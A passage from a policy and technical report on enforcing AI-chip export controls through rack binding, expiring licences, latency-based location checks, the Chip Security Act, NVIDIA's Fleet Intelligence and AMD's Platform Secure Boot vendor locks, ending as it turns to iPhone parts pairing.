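| Whole-system move | Keeps running | Runs until its licences run out, if the regulator learns of the move | Same as an operating licence |
| Restart while the regulator is unreachable | Works | Depends on the design | Depends on the design |
| Regulator shuts down for good | Runs until a part needs re-pairing | Stops when licences run out | Stops when licences run out |

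Combining the two measures catches more moves than either alone, but it requires regular contact with the regulator. With offline licensing, this contact doesn't have to be live, so the owner of an isolated data center could request licences by email and carry them in on a storage device.

In Petrie's 2024 design, a power cut wastes the licence in use, but an owner can store several, so the chip can restart with the next one. But owners can also stockpile licences, so if a regulator stops issuing them in an emergency, the chips might keep running for months. Petrie suggests requiring owners to prove they have used their old licences before they are issued more.

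The embedded design prevents stockpiling because each licence is valid only for a random number that the block has just generated. Each restart produces new numbers, so licences stored before a restart won't work after it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests licences that last for days, to allow time to repair a broken connection. This helps if only the network fails. If a storm cuts both the power and the network, every GPU at the site stays off after the power returns until someone reaches the authorizer by satellite or delivers the licences physically.

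Isolated sites could also object because the requests could leak secrets. The paper estimates that each request sends about 10 kilobytes out of the chip, which would cover several hundred blocks with one 128-bit number each. Ten thousand blocks would send 160 kilobytes. Either amount could easily hide a stolen encryption key, and someone inspecting the outgoing data couldn't tell an encrypted secret from a random number.

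With a local binding, none of this traffic leaves the rack, and the accelerators need only their host to restart after a power cut. This makes local binding clearly better for honest owners when smugglers are likely to move parts. If smugglers move whole systems, the host goes with the chips, and only contact with someone outside can stop them from running.

### The dispute over kill switches

Whoever signs the licences can stop the chips by refusing to sign, which has made the idea politically difficult. In May 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who had designed chips as a physicist, announced plans for a bill. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), he wanted rules to track chips after their sale and to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Reuters described the start-up lock as technically more complex than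 tracking. The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsored that month, covers tracking but doesn't require a lock.

Location tracking alone alarmed Beijing. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported that Chinese officials summoned NVIDIA around the end of July 2025 over American location-tracking efforts and alleged security risks in its H20 chips, which Washington had just allowed it to sell in China. China's cybersecurity regulator asked whether such features could be backdoors that gave the United States access to secure systems. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that NVIDIA denies this.

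NVIDIA responded with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The company calls such features permanent flaws and a gift to hackers, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. This is a reasonable concern about licences. A thief who stole the signing key could unlock every chip, and an attacker who destroyed all copies of it would disable every chip permanently. To reduce these risks, Petrie's designs include backup copies, separate keys for different batches and a requirement that several regulators sign together. Only leaving out the lock would remove the risks entirely.

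Supporters of tracking reply that a location check disables nothing. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only rules out reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A chipmaker could still add one voluntarily, and a later law could require one.

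Foster now plans such a law. In November 2026, he told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027 requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026). The Argentine news site Infobae reports that each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. Foster also said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", when discussing the tracking measures, not licences. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA hasn't confirmed his account.

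NVIDIA has since moved closer to the supporters on tracking. On 30 November, it said that AI cloud providers outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can verify where GPUs are. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* notes that the software doesn't send data directly to NVIDIA. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company hasn't disclosed any penalties for providers that fail to comply. Nothing in its announcement suggests that the GPUs would stop working.

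The supporters are right that software that times a signed reply doesn't need any control over the chip's work. But a location check becomes part of a kill switch if a regulator uses the result to decide whether to renew a licence. Foster has backed both measures since 2025, so Beijing has some reason to treat the tracking as a possible first step towards one.

### Whether a local binding escapes the objection

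At least while the hardware stays intact, a local binding with a published design is neither a backdoor, which gives someone hidden access, nor a kill switch, which lets someone else stop the machine. It sends nothing to a foreign server and needs no permission to keep running, so every bound rack would still start even if relations between two countries collapsed.

But the authority that approves re-pairing would have a slower kind of control, because it could refuse to enrol replacements. If 5 percent of a rack's GPUs fail each year and none are replaced, the rack loses about 14 percent of its GPUs in three years. If the rack's only keyholder fails and the authority refuses to enrol a new one, all 72 GPUs stop at once and stay off. A quorum or an enrolled backup keyholder would make such a sudden loss much less likely, but the authority could still veto repairs.

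A local binding also gives hackers something to attack. Malware in the switch tray could keep the tray from answering the GPUs' challenges, which would halt the rack. The owner could recover by restoring the tray's firmware, unless the GPUs had disabled themselves permanently. This is another reason to prefer a stop that a successful check can end.

A buyer also can't easily confirm that the lock has no hidden remote command. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes auditing the design independently and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorized changes. Signed firmware creates a similar problem even without a binding, because a manufacturer could release an update that disables a GPU. An owner can decline the update, but may then have to go without security fixes.

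The objection would mostly disappear if owners held the re-pairing key. That would suit a company worried about theft, but it wouldn't stop an owner who wants to smuggle the chips. For governed chips, the buyer's government and the seller's government could each hold a key. Either could approve a routine repair, but both would have to approve a move to a new site. The seller would then have to trust the buyer's government not to pass off moves as repairs.

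## Tie the host to a place

An accelerator bound to a rack still runs if the whole rack is moved, so binding alone does not guard against relocation of the entire system. To enforce an export rule, a regulator also needs evidence that the rack is still at its declared site. That evidence can come from timing the rack's replies, visiting the site or keeping records.

### Timing a signed reply

A landmark is a server whose position the regulator knows and trusts. It sends a device a new random number and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the device can be no further away than

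r = ½ × t × v

where t is the round-trip time and v is the signal speed. The half is there because the signal travels out and back. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, for example, the signal has covered at most 0.01 × 200,000 = 2,000 km, and the device is at most 1,000 km from the landmark. With several landmarks, the device must lie inside every circle, and a claimed location outside any of them is false.

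The device's owner can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster. A delay only enlarges the circle of possible locations, which still contains the device. A fast reply therefore proves that the device is near the landmark, but a slow one proves very little, because the owner can make a nearby device seem far away. So it is pointless to wait for replies to show that a chip is in a forbidden country. The rule has to require fast replies from a permitted region and treat slow or missing ones as failed checks.

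Circles this large are often good enough for export rules. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan and even further from the Chinese mainland, so a device that answers a Singapore landmark within 19 milliseconds can't be in either. Checks near a border are harder, because a data center 50 km from the border needs a landmark close enough for replies within half a millisecond.

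The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, favours timing methods over satellite positioning. Satellite positioning is far more precise, but an owner can fake it with about $200 worth of equipment. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that timing methods are precise to roughly 10 to 1,000 km, and that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

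The reply also has to prove which device sent it. Suppose a smuggler moves a rack from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, and leaves a cheap computer in its place. If the landmark accepts any reply, the computer can answer within a millisecond and the rack appears not to have moved. If the reply must include the rack's signature on the landmark's random number, the computer has to forward the number to Shenzhen and wait for an answer, which adds at least 25 milliseconds. This works only while the rack's secret key stays inside the rack, because a smuggler who extracts the key can copy it to the computer left behind.

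Signing takes time as well, and each millisecond adds 100 km to the radius. A small security chip that needs 10 milliseconds per signature would add 1,000 km. To avoid this, the device and the landmark can agree on a session key before the timing starts, so the timed reply needs only a quick MAC.

IAPS warns that private fibre lines can carry replies faster than the public internet. These lines could fool a system that estimates distance from typical internet delays, but not this formula, which already assumes a straight fibre with no other delays. Radio links could fool the formula, because radio signals travel at nearly 300,000 km per second. A regulator who expects smugglers to build such links should use the higher speed, which raises the distance in the example from 1,000 km to 1,500 km.

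### Using a fingerprint instead of a key

Many rented GPUs don't let the customer request a signed report. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested whether a customer could identify and locate such a GPU with ordinary software. They rented five different models of NVIDIA GPU. Their program measures how long each processing unit takes to read from different parts of the GPU's memory. These times depend partly on the chip's layout, so together they can serve as a fingerprint.

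The map barely changes over time. During six hours at full load, an RTX 5090 produced 358 snapshots, and each correlated with the first at more than 0.9997. Alpay and Alpay compared the RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000 to test whether fingerprints differ between chips. A simple classifier assigned every processing unit to the right chip.

But these two chips are different models, with 170 and 188 active processing units. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that their comparison doesn't show whether the method can distinguish chips of the same model, and they rely on earlier fingerprinting research for that.

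The location test placed a rented B200 within 44 km of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. It used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measurement devices, 169 of which got a response from the B200. The researchers discarded one device because its response time was impossibly short for its registered position, and used the other 168. The nearest device measured a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which by itself means the B200 was at most 79 km from that device.

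The 44 km figure is more impressive than the 11 decoys. In a looser test of a machine in Sofia, the decoys included Sydney, Tokyo and New York, which are far enough from Bulgaria to rule out easily. Even so, the smallest circle in that test had a radius of 3,168 km, and the test did not rule out Reykjavik. For an older V100 with fewer landmarks nearby, the method achieved 270 km. Precision seems to depend mostly on having a reliable landmark close by.

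The method doesn't fully solve the problem of a stand-in at the old site. Alpay and Alpay argue that a stand-in couldn't reproduce the real GPU's fingerprint, but it might only need to relay it. The timed packets went to a network port on the server, not to the GPU, so a computer at the claimed site could answer them itself and pass along a fingerprint from a GPU in another country. A full snapshot of the GPU takes about 2.5 seconds, in which a signal in fibre could travel 500,000 km. A GPU with its own key can prevent this relaying by computing a MAC within the time limit.

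### Inspections and records

An inspector who checks a rack's signature over a direct connection doesn't need a landmark. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes on-site inspections as effective but labour-intensive, and best suited to high-risk exports. Video inspections take less work, but owners can stage them or fake the footage with AI.

The United States also has few inspectors to send. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* notes that one export-control officer covers all of Southeast Asia.

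Inspections work poorly if the owner knows when to expect them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the act mentions only "periodic" inspections, which need not be random or at short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, because a smuggler with enough warning could bring the real accelerators back for the day, and every signature would be valid. Rack binding makes this harder, because the smuggler would have to bring back whole racks instead of boxes of modules.

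Records make these checks usable. The binding record links each GPU to its rack, and a register links each rack to its site. If a rack moves lawfully, the regulator changes one entry for the rack instead of 72 for its GPUs. Without the register, an inspector wouldn't know which keys to expect at a site.

In September 2026, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the options. According to the summary on CSET's *export controls* page, timed replies and physical inspections are the two best methods, and timed replies are more cost-effective. The researchers conclude that the best system would probably combine timed replies with a few inspections.

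### Law and industry practice in December 2026

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check on AI chips that go abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

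On 3 December, the bill got the last approval it needed to go, with minimal changes, into the annual defence bill, the journalist Maggie Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, but it has done so every year for half a century.

The version that Michigan congressman Bill Huizenga (2026) offered in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* in June gives a good idea of what the law would require. It accepts several kinds of check:

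- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular statements from a trusted company that it still controls and can account for all the chips
- timed replies to a landmark server
- anything else that the Commerce Department finds convincing.

The department could also keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user. It would have to issue a final rule within a year, using methods that are already feasible when the act becomes law. Stronger mechanisms could take up to four years, because the department would have two years to assess them and another two to require them.

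The act would not require anyone to adopt binding, because of the clause on kill switches. Huizenga's text also doesn't direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. But the last category might allow a company to offer binding, with a location check on each rack, as its own way to comply. The definition of covered chips includes complete computers but leaves out network switch chips, which would probably hold the keys in rack binding.

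If the department chose audits, companies would probably have to do most of them. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would need ten full-time government employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. The tasks it lists are writing rules, processing licences, finding unlicensed exporters and preparing reports. Ten people couldn't do all that and also regularly inspect data centers around the world.

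NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, which became generally available in May 2026, is mainly a tool for monitoring data centers, but it can already do part of this job. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes a program on each server that reads data from the GPUs and sends it to an NVIDIA cloud service. On NVIDIA's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the program also collects cryptographic attestation. The time messages take to reach NVIDIA's servers can show which country a GPU is in, according to a Reuters report cited in Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

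NVIDIA's monitoring software can't disable a GPU, and when NVIDIA first presented it, owners could decline to install it. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs therefore doubted that it would do much against smuggling.

In early November 2026, NVIDIA began requiring Fleet Intelligence for cloud providers in Southeast Asia that want to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, it extended the requirement to some overseas AI cloud providers and promised to check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. NVIDIA says the tool now covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs.

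The effect of this requirement is hard to judge. TecnoAndroid notes that NVIDIA has given no timetable and hasn't explained exactly how it will verify locations. According to Tom's Hardware, the company also doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software. The requirement should influence cloud providers that want to keep buying from NVIDIA, but a shell company that plans to buy once and disappear has much less to lose.

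### What binding adds if each chip can prove its location

If every governed GPU had its own key and could send timed replies to landmarks, a smuggled GPU would have to reply from the wrong place or stop replying, whether it was moved alone or inside its rack. The table compares this arrangement with one in which each GPU runs only in its own rack and only the racks reply to landmarks.

| Situation | Location check on every GPU | Binding, with a location check on each rack |
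|---|---|---|
| One GPU goes abroad | Reveals its location or falls silent, but can run | Cannot run |
| A whole rack goes abroad | All 72 GPUs reveal their location or fall silent, but can run | The rack reveals its location or falls silent, but its GPUs can run |
| A GPU is in storage | Silent, and might be running elsewhere | Silent, but can run only in its rack |
| The site is offline | Needs inspections of GPUs | Needs inspections of racks |
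| A smuggler extracts one key | One GPU can fake its location | Up to 72 GPUs can |

Binding helps most with silent GPUs. If 2 percent of a fleet of 100,000 GPUs is switched off at any time, as spares or for repairs, a regulator who checks individual GPUs has 2,000 that don't reply. They could be on a shelf or running in another country. If each is worth $35,000, a smuggler could hide up to $70 million worth among them. With binding, a silent GPU can't be running elsewhere if its rack still replies from the right place, so the regulator only has to investigate silent racks. A deadline would solve part of this problem without binding. For instance, owners could be required to switch on any GPU that has been silent for a month or show it to an inspector.

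Some data centers have no outside connection for security reasons, which makes them harder to deal with. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund presents on-site audits as the option for them, but an inspection only proves that the accelerators were there that day. Between inspections, binding stops anyone from using the accelerators elsewhere without taking the racks too, and an inspector could seal the racks to the floor or leave a camera pointed at them.

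Having one rack answer for 72 GPUs means the GPUs need no route to the outside world, which leaves operators with fewer channels that could leak secrets. This is the main advantage. Sending fewer messages matters less, because even 100,000 GPUs that each reply once a day send only a little more than one reply per second. The location estimate also stays tight. If a rack is within 79 km of a landmark and each GPU requires its rack to answer within 0.01 milliseconds, which means from at most 1 km away, every running GPU is within 80 km of the landmark. The disadvantage is that the rack's key becomes more valuable to a smuggler.

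Binding would give inspectors fewer devices to check, which makes a full count much easier but barely helps when they check a random sample. Take a site with 100 racks, or 7,200 GPUs, from which a smuggler has removed 5 percent. A full count means checking 100 racks with binding and 7,200 GPUs without it. With a random sample, inspectors need to check 45 racks with binding and 59 GPUs without it to have a 95 percent chance of finding something missing.

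For data centers that are online, binding probably adds too little to justify its drawbacks. Most of the known smuggling by value involved complete servers, which only the location check can catch. That check should also already raise an alarm if a transplanted GPU reveals its new location or stops replying. Existing GPUs can send timed replies using software, whereas binding requires changes to the GPU and makes repairs depend on an authority's approval. If the regulator also issues expiring licences and renews them only after a successful location check, GPUs that stop replying will eventually stop working without any binding, including those moved with their racks.

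By the time an official investigates an alarm, the GPU may already be working in a country where the official has no power. A bound GPU that left without its rack would be useless on arrival. Expiring licences can also make a smuggled GPU useless, though somewhat later, and they work whether or not the rack moved with it. Binding has the clearest advantage at offline sites whose owners won't accept expiring licences, and these sites are probably a small part of the market.

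## Decide whether the lock can be undone: server processors tied to one vendor

A host can fail long before the accelerator bound to it does, and an owner may want to sell one without the other, so the designer has to decide whether anyone can change a binding once it exists. Some server makers have already chosen a permanent lock for ordinary processors. Dell has used an AMD feature called Platform Secure Boot (PSB) to lock processors to its own machines since at least 2018, and Lenovo later did the same. This is the closest thing to host binding now in use in data centers, although AMD designed PSB to protect firmware, not to control where processors go.

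### How a server locks its processor

AMD's EPYC server processors leave the factory unlocked. Each contains a small second processor, the AMD Secure Processor, which starts first and holds back the main cores until it has checked the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. Cloudflare's *Anchoring Trust* and IOActive's *Exploring AMD Platform Secure Boot* (2024) describe the check in some detail. The first start in a machine with PSB goes roughly like this:

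1. The secure processor reads AMD's root public key from a memory chip on the motherboard and compares it with a hash built into the processor.
2. It uses the root key to check AMD's signature on the server maker's public key, which is on the same memory chip.
3. It burns the server maker's identity into one-time fuses.
4. It uses the server maker's key to check the signature on the first part of the BIOS.
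5. If everything matches, it releases the main cores.

At later starts, the fuses already contain an identity. If a processor from a Dell server is on a motherboard with Lenovo's firmware, its main cores stay off.

IOActive, a security firm, found that the fuses that lock the processor to a vendor burn automatically at the first start if the firmware includes the feature. For Dell's machines, this usually happens in the factory, according to *Defense in-depth* (Khatri and Phelps, 2019). A new processor that a customer buys elsewhere and installs later is permanently locked in the same way.

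ServeTheHome, a website that reviews servers, discovered the lock by accident in 2018. Its testers put an EPYC 7251 into a Dell PowerEdge R7415, and afterwards the processor wouldn't work in their other machines. They could still move processors between Supermicro and Tyan servers.

AMD told ServeTheHome that the feature defends against malware hidden in the BIOS. Such malware is dangerous because it runs before the operating system, and the software that might detect it relies on the BIOS. In *Lenovo Using PSB on Threadripper and EPYC Systems To Reduce CPU Tampering*, Klotz presented theft prevention as the purpose, which doesn't match AMD's explanation. Making stolen processors harder to use seems to be a side effect.

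Cloudflare, which runs a worldwide network of servers, tested what happens when the check fails. It installed signed firmware on a few machines, then put an older, unsigned version back on one of them. That machine wouldn't start until the signed version was reinstalled through the management controller. The fuses are permanent, but a machine that fails the check can start again once the right firmware is restored.

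With PSB, the processor already checks the machine around it and won't run if the check fails, something NVIDIA's GPUs don't appear to do.

### What the fuses record

The fields that Cloudflare and IOActive describe add up to only 21 bits:

| Fuse field | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor number | 8 bits | Identifies the manufacturer |
| Model number | 4 bits | Identifies one of the manufacturer's platforms |
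| Key revision | 4 bits | Lets the processor reject older signing keys |
| Optional restrictions | 3 bits | Control debugging, AMD-signed firmware and the rejection of old keys |
| Enable and lock | 2 bits | Switch the check on and make the settings final |

Twenty-one bits are far too few for a public key, so the server maker's key stays on the motherboard. The processor accepts that key because AMD has signed it together with the vendor number. There is also no room for a motherboard's serial number. The vendor and model numbers have at most 4,096 combinations, so they can identify a company and perhaps a product line, but not an individual machine.

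Dell's publications are inconsistent about what the fuses lock a processor to. *Securing the Digital Frontier* (2024) says that the fuses bind each processor to "a specific motherboard", but further down the same page it says that the lock is to the vendor's signing key "rather than the motherboard". *Cybersecurity is in our DNA* (2024), an infographic from the same month, advertises the feature as "Lock CPU to server to prevent swaps". AMD's statement and the fuse fields both support the signing-key version, so a processor from one Dell server should run in any compatible Dell server that uses the same key.

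In effect, the lock accepts any motherboard with that vendor's firmware. Klotz points out in *Lenovo Locks Threadripper 5000 Pro CPUs to P620 Workstation Systems* that it doesn't stop thieves who use machines from the same manufacturer. If GPUs had such a lock, a smuggler could buy an ordinary server of the right brand and move them into it.

The check is also weaker than the host signature in the pairing protocol, because the processor verifies a signature on a file, and the same file passes every time. The processor doesn't send a new random number that only a particular chip could sign. Someone could therefore copy Dell's signed firmware to another company's board and pass the signature check, although the firmware might not work with that board's hardware.

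Recording a vendor number instead of a key lets the vendor replace a stolen key. The vendor asks AMD to sign a new key, distributes new firmware, and burns another bit of the revision field so that processors reject the old key. Cloudflare describes this field as a unary counter, so each increase uses up one bit and four bits allow four replacements.

Intel's comparable feature, Boot Guard, stores in hardware a hash derived from the vendor's key. After some vendors' keys leaked, their devices were still vulnerable years later because nobody could change the hash, according to a presentation published by the UEFI Forum (2025), the industry association for this kind of firmware.

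A leak of the manufacturer's private key would still be serious for AMD's customers. Someone with that key could sign altered firmware, and AMD's existing signature on the matching public key would still be valid. Every processor locked to the key would accept the firmware until the manufacturer retired the key. Cloudflare's claim that an attacker needs both AMD's private key and the manufacturer's to compromise the system therefore seems too optimistic.

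A locked processor will also accept firmware signed by AMD, unless the manufacturer burns in the optional restriction that prevents this. In principle, AMD could sign firmware for other boards so that processors that no longer have a suitable motherboard could be used again. There is no public sign that it does so for used processors. The same exception in an accelerator would let the chipmaker make stranded hardware usable again, but the buyer's government and the regulator would both have to trust the chipmaker not to misuse it.

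### What Dell, Lenovo and HPE chose

In ServeTheHome's *AMD PSB Vendor Locks EPYC CPUs for Enhanced Security at a Cost*, Dell acknowledged that a locked processor would work only in another PowerEdge server. It called moving processors elsewhere "a rather limited use case" when customers retire old equipment, and said it preferred to err on the side of security.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) instead puts the root of trust in its own management controller, which checks the firmware, and burns nothing into the processor. Its customers can therefore move an AMD processor to another company's server. HPE first told ServeTheHome that it used AMD's feature, then corrected itself in September 2020.

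HPE's design suggests that protecting firmware doesn't require locking the processor, because a component that stays on the board can check the firmware instead. But if someone moves a Dell-locked processor to a board with altered firmware, it won't start, while a processor from an HPE server has no such defence of its own. This difference is decisive for governed accelerators, because a check that stays on the old board can't stop a chip from running after it has been moved.

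Lenovo also locks AMD processors. ServeTheHome's *Lenovo is Using AMD PSB to Vendor Lock AMD CPUs* reported that the company had confirmed using the feature in its EPYC servers. The website investigated after a reader bought several Lenovo ThinkStation P620 workstations and found that their Threadripper Pro processors were locked to Lenovo. According to Klotz, Lenovo continued the practice with the next generation of these processors in 2022.

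Laptop makers were less consistent. IOActive found PSB switched off on almost all the machines it tested. Acer replied that the feature was optional. Lenovo said it had made PSB standard on its consumer laptops in 2022, but that switching it on in older ones would probably frustrate customers if anything went wrong. This suggests that even a company that puts permanent locks on new machines hesitates to add them to machines already in use.

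It is less clear whether server makers lock recent processors. An AMD white paper from March 2025 lists a secure processor and root of trust among the features of the EPYC 9005, the fifth generation of EPYC. AMD's security features vary between generations, and AMD tells customers that server makers or cloud providers have to enable them. None of the three server makers seems to have said publicly whether it locks EPYC 9005 processors.

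At least one board for these processors appears not to enforce a lock. In May 2026, 3mdeb's *Gigabyte MZ33-AR1 Dasharo v0.9.0 Released* (2026) announced independent firmware for a Gigabyte server board that takes EPYC 9005 processors. If the processor required Gigabyte's signature, it presumably couldn't start with this firmware. But one retail board is weak evidence of what Dell or Lenovo ship to large customers.

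### Buying and repairing locked processors

A locked processor looks exactly like an unlocked one. If it doesn't start in a buyer's server, the buyer can't easily tell whether the cause is the fuses, a dead chip, or dust in the socket. IOActive's software can read the fuse settings, but it runs on the processor's main cores, so it can't check a processor that won't start.

Locked processors reach the second-hand market in several ways. ServeTheHome explains that some customers order a server with the cheapest processor, replace it with a better one from another seller, and resell the original. Recyclers also take apart old servers from very large data centers, because the complete machines often don't suit other buyers' facilities. The site's own first hosting servers had belonged to Twitter and Facebook. Either kind of resale is risky if the processor has ever started in a machine that locks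 it.

Even testing a processor can reduce its value. If a reseller tries an unlocked one in a Dell server with the feature, the test locks it to Dell. It is safer to start with a board that doesn't burn fuses. If the processor works there, it is unlocked. If it doesn't, the reseller can try a compatible Dell server and then a Lenovo one. This takes at least three machines for each processor socket type, which a large recycler may have but a small buyer probably won't.

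There doesn't seem to be a reliable public comparison of prices for locked and unlocked EPYC processors, but a simple example shows how locking can hurt sellers of unlocked ones. Suppose a used processor is worth $1,000 to a buyer if it works in their server, and one in five on the market is locked to a vendor the buyer doesn't use. If the buyer can't tell which are locked or return those that don't work, an untested processor is worth at most $800 to them. Sellers of unlocked processors then lose at least $200 on each one, unless they can prove it is unlocked.

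ServeTheHome recommended that anyone who removes an EPYC processor document which machine it came from, so that the record can travel with it, but noted that the industry doesn't keep such records. Even when its lock prevents it from computing, a governed accelerator could respond to a status request with a signed statement that it is bound and details of where a buyer can apply for release. An honest buyer could check before paying. The lock would then deter theft, because a buyer of stolen goods would also learn that the accelerator was worthless.

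When a motherboard fails, the owner of a locked processor has to buy a replacement from the original vendor, as Klotz notes. This is usually tolerable while the vendor sells suitable boards at a reasonable price. If the vendor leaves the business or stops supporting the model, a working processor may be usable only in another used machine of the same brand.

People disagree about how much this matters. ServeTheHome expects the lock to create more electronic waste, whereas Dell points to its recycling programmes. Dell is probably right that most large customers never move a processor between brands. One reader who buys new Dell servers commented that they didn't care what happened to the chips afterwards. But the lock still costs the first owner money, because recyclers will offer less for equipment they can't sell in parts.

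ServeTheHome also suggested a setting that would permanently prevent a processor from being used in locked systems, so that buyers of used chips would at least know what they were getting. IOActive found that the fuses already allow something similar, since PSB stays off permanently if the settings are made final while the enable bit is unset. This might be useful for ordinary processors, but on a governed accelerator it would be a loophole, since an owner could choose it before enrolment.

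### Server locks that can be undone

Some other locks in Dell's servers are reversible. According to Dell, a self-encrypting drive's key ties it to one server and one RAID controller, the component that manages the drives, so another server can't read the data. In another setup, the server gets permission from a separate key manager every time it starts. If someone moves the server out of the key manager's reach, its storage stays locked.

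The key manager resembles the keyholder in cluster binding. It makes repairs fairly simple because the lock depends on a key that the owner controls. The drive keeps no permanent record of a particular server. The owner can also erase the key inside a drive, which makes the old data unreadable but leaves the drive reusable.

Erasure works because Dell's customers want to protect their data. One ServeTheHome reader proposed that AMD's processors do the same, deleting their stored keys when installed in a new machine and then starting normally. That could protect the previous owner's secrets without producing scrap. It would be useless for governed accelerators because a smuggler wants the computing power and doesn't mind losing the data.

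AMD's newer processors also have a reversible defence for firmware. Dasharo's *AMD platform security features* describes ROM Armor, which gives the secure processor sole control of the memory chip that holds the BIOS. Malware in the operating system can't rewrite the firmware, but the owner can switch the protection off for a single start to install an update. Someone with physical access can still rewrite the firmware by connecting a separate programming device to the chip. ROM Armor therefore protects well against remote attackers, but a regulator worried about smuggling has to assume physical access.

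Replacing a motherboard shows three other ways to deal with a lost host. Technicians usually copy the machine's old serial number to the new board so that warranty and inventory records still match. Activation codes for paid features often depend on that number, so they either work again once it is copied or the vendor issues new ones. Keys inside a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that many servers use to protect encrypted disks, can't be copied like this. If the module goes with the old board, the owner needs a separately stored recovery key to read the disks.

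The identity of a governed accelerator's host should be impossible to copy to another board, like a key in a TPM. If the part that holds this identity fails, an authority should issue a new binding record, much as a vendor issues a new activation code.

### The choice for accelerators

AMD's feature combines a permanent lock with a loosely defined host. An accelerator designer could choose a narrower host, a reversible lock, or both.

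| Bound to | Transfer it blocks | If the lock is permanent | If an authority can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | To another vendor's hardware | The owner needs the same supplier for life | The owner can switch suppliers |
| Owner | To hardware without that owner's firmware | Parts have almost no resale value | Resale needs a release |
| Single machine | To any other machine | A failed host turns working accelerators into scrap | A failed host causes a delay |

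Binding an accelerator to a vendor would do little to stop relocation. NVIDIA makes the baseboards for its own GPU modules, so an NVIDIA-only lock could block improvised adapters and perhaps home-made boards for desoldered chips. But the GPUs would still run on any compatible NVIDIA baseboard, and the smugglers in the New Jersey case had many of these baseboards.

Binding an accelerator to its owner is more useful against thieves. Cloudflare's setup comes close to this, because its server manufacturer signs firmware specifically for Cloudflare. If an accelerator ran only with such firmware, a thief would need a machine containing Cloudflare's version to use it. An owner smuggling the accelerator could copy that firmware to a machine abroad, so binding to an owner suits a company protecting its property better than a government enforcing an export rule.

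That leaves a single machine or a single rack as the target for governed chips. A permanent lock would be expensive here. In the earlier example of server binding with 576 GPUs, failed keyholders strand about six working GPUs a year. If nobody could re-pair them, the owner would lose about $200,000 a year at $35,000 per GPU, and 5 percent of the fleet over five years. Backup keyholders would reduce the loss, but the owner still couldn't sell a working tray on its own after closing a data center.

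The best argument for a permanent lock is that there is no release key to steal and no official to deceive or bribe. This matters because the smuggling cases involved forged documents and alleged insiders. But like a reversible lock, a permanent one doesn't stop people from moving the whole system, so honest owners would bear most of the burden.

A reversible binding to a machine or rack is therefore the better choice. The pairing protocol allows this because the authority can replace the signed record that names the host. AMD's key revision field works like a small version of that protocol's counter, since each burned bit disables an old key without making the new one permanent. Four changes would probably be too few for an accelerator that may outlast several hosts, so its designer should provide more fuses or protected memory.

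GPUs also shouldn't enrol automatically the way AMD's processors do. If they did, a technician who briefly tested a new GPU in the wrong rack would create a binding that only the authority could correct. A short diagnostic mode, in which the GPU tests its circuits but accepts no outside work, would let technicians check the GPU before enrolling it.

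## Let repaired machines pair again: smartphone parts

AMD's fuses permanently tie a processor to one vendor. Apple also ties iPhone parts to particular phones, but it can update the record after a repair, and since 2024 owners have been able to make many of these updates themselves. Phones break far more often than servers change owners, so Apple's experience is a useful test of whether people will accept a lock that has to keep working after repairs.

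### How a phone recognises its parts

Displays, batteries, cameras and several other iPhone parts carry a small chip that stores a serial number. The logic board, the phone's main circuit board, keeps a record of the numbers it expects. iFixit, a company that publishes repair guides and sells parts and tools, describes the process, known as parts pairing:

1. The phone reads the number stored on each part.
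2. It compares that number with the record in an encrypted area of the main processor's memory.
3. If they match, the part works normally.
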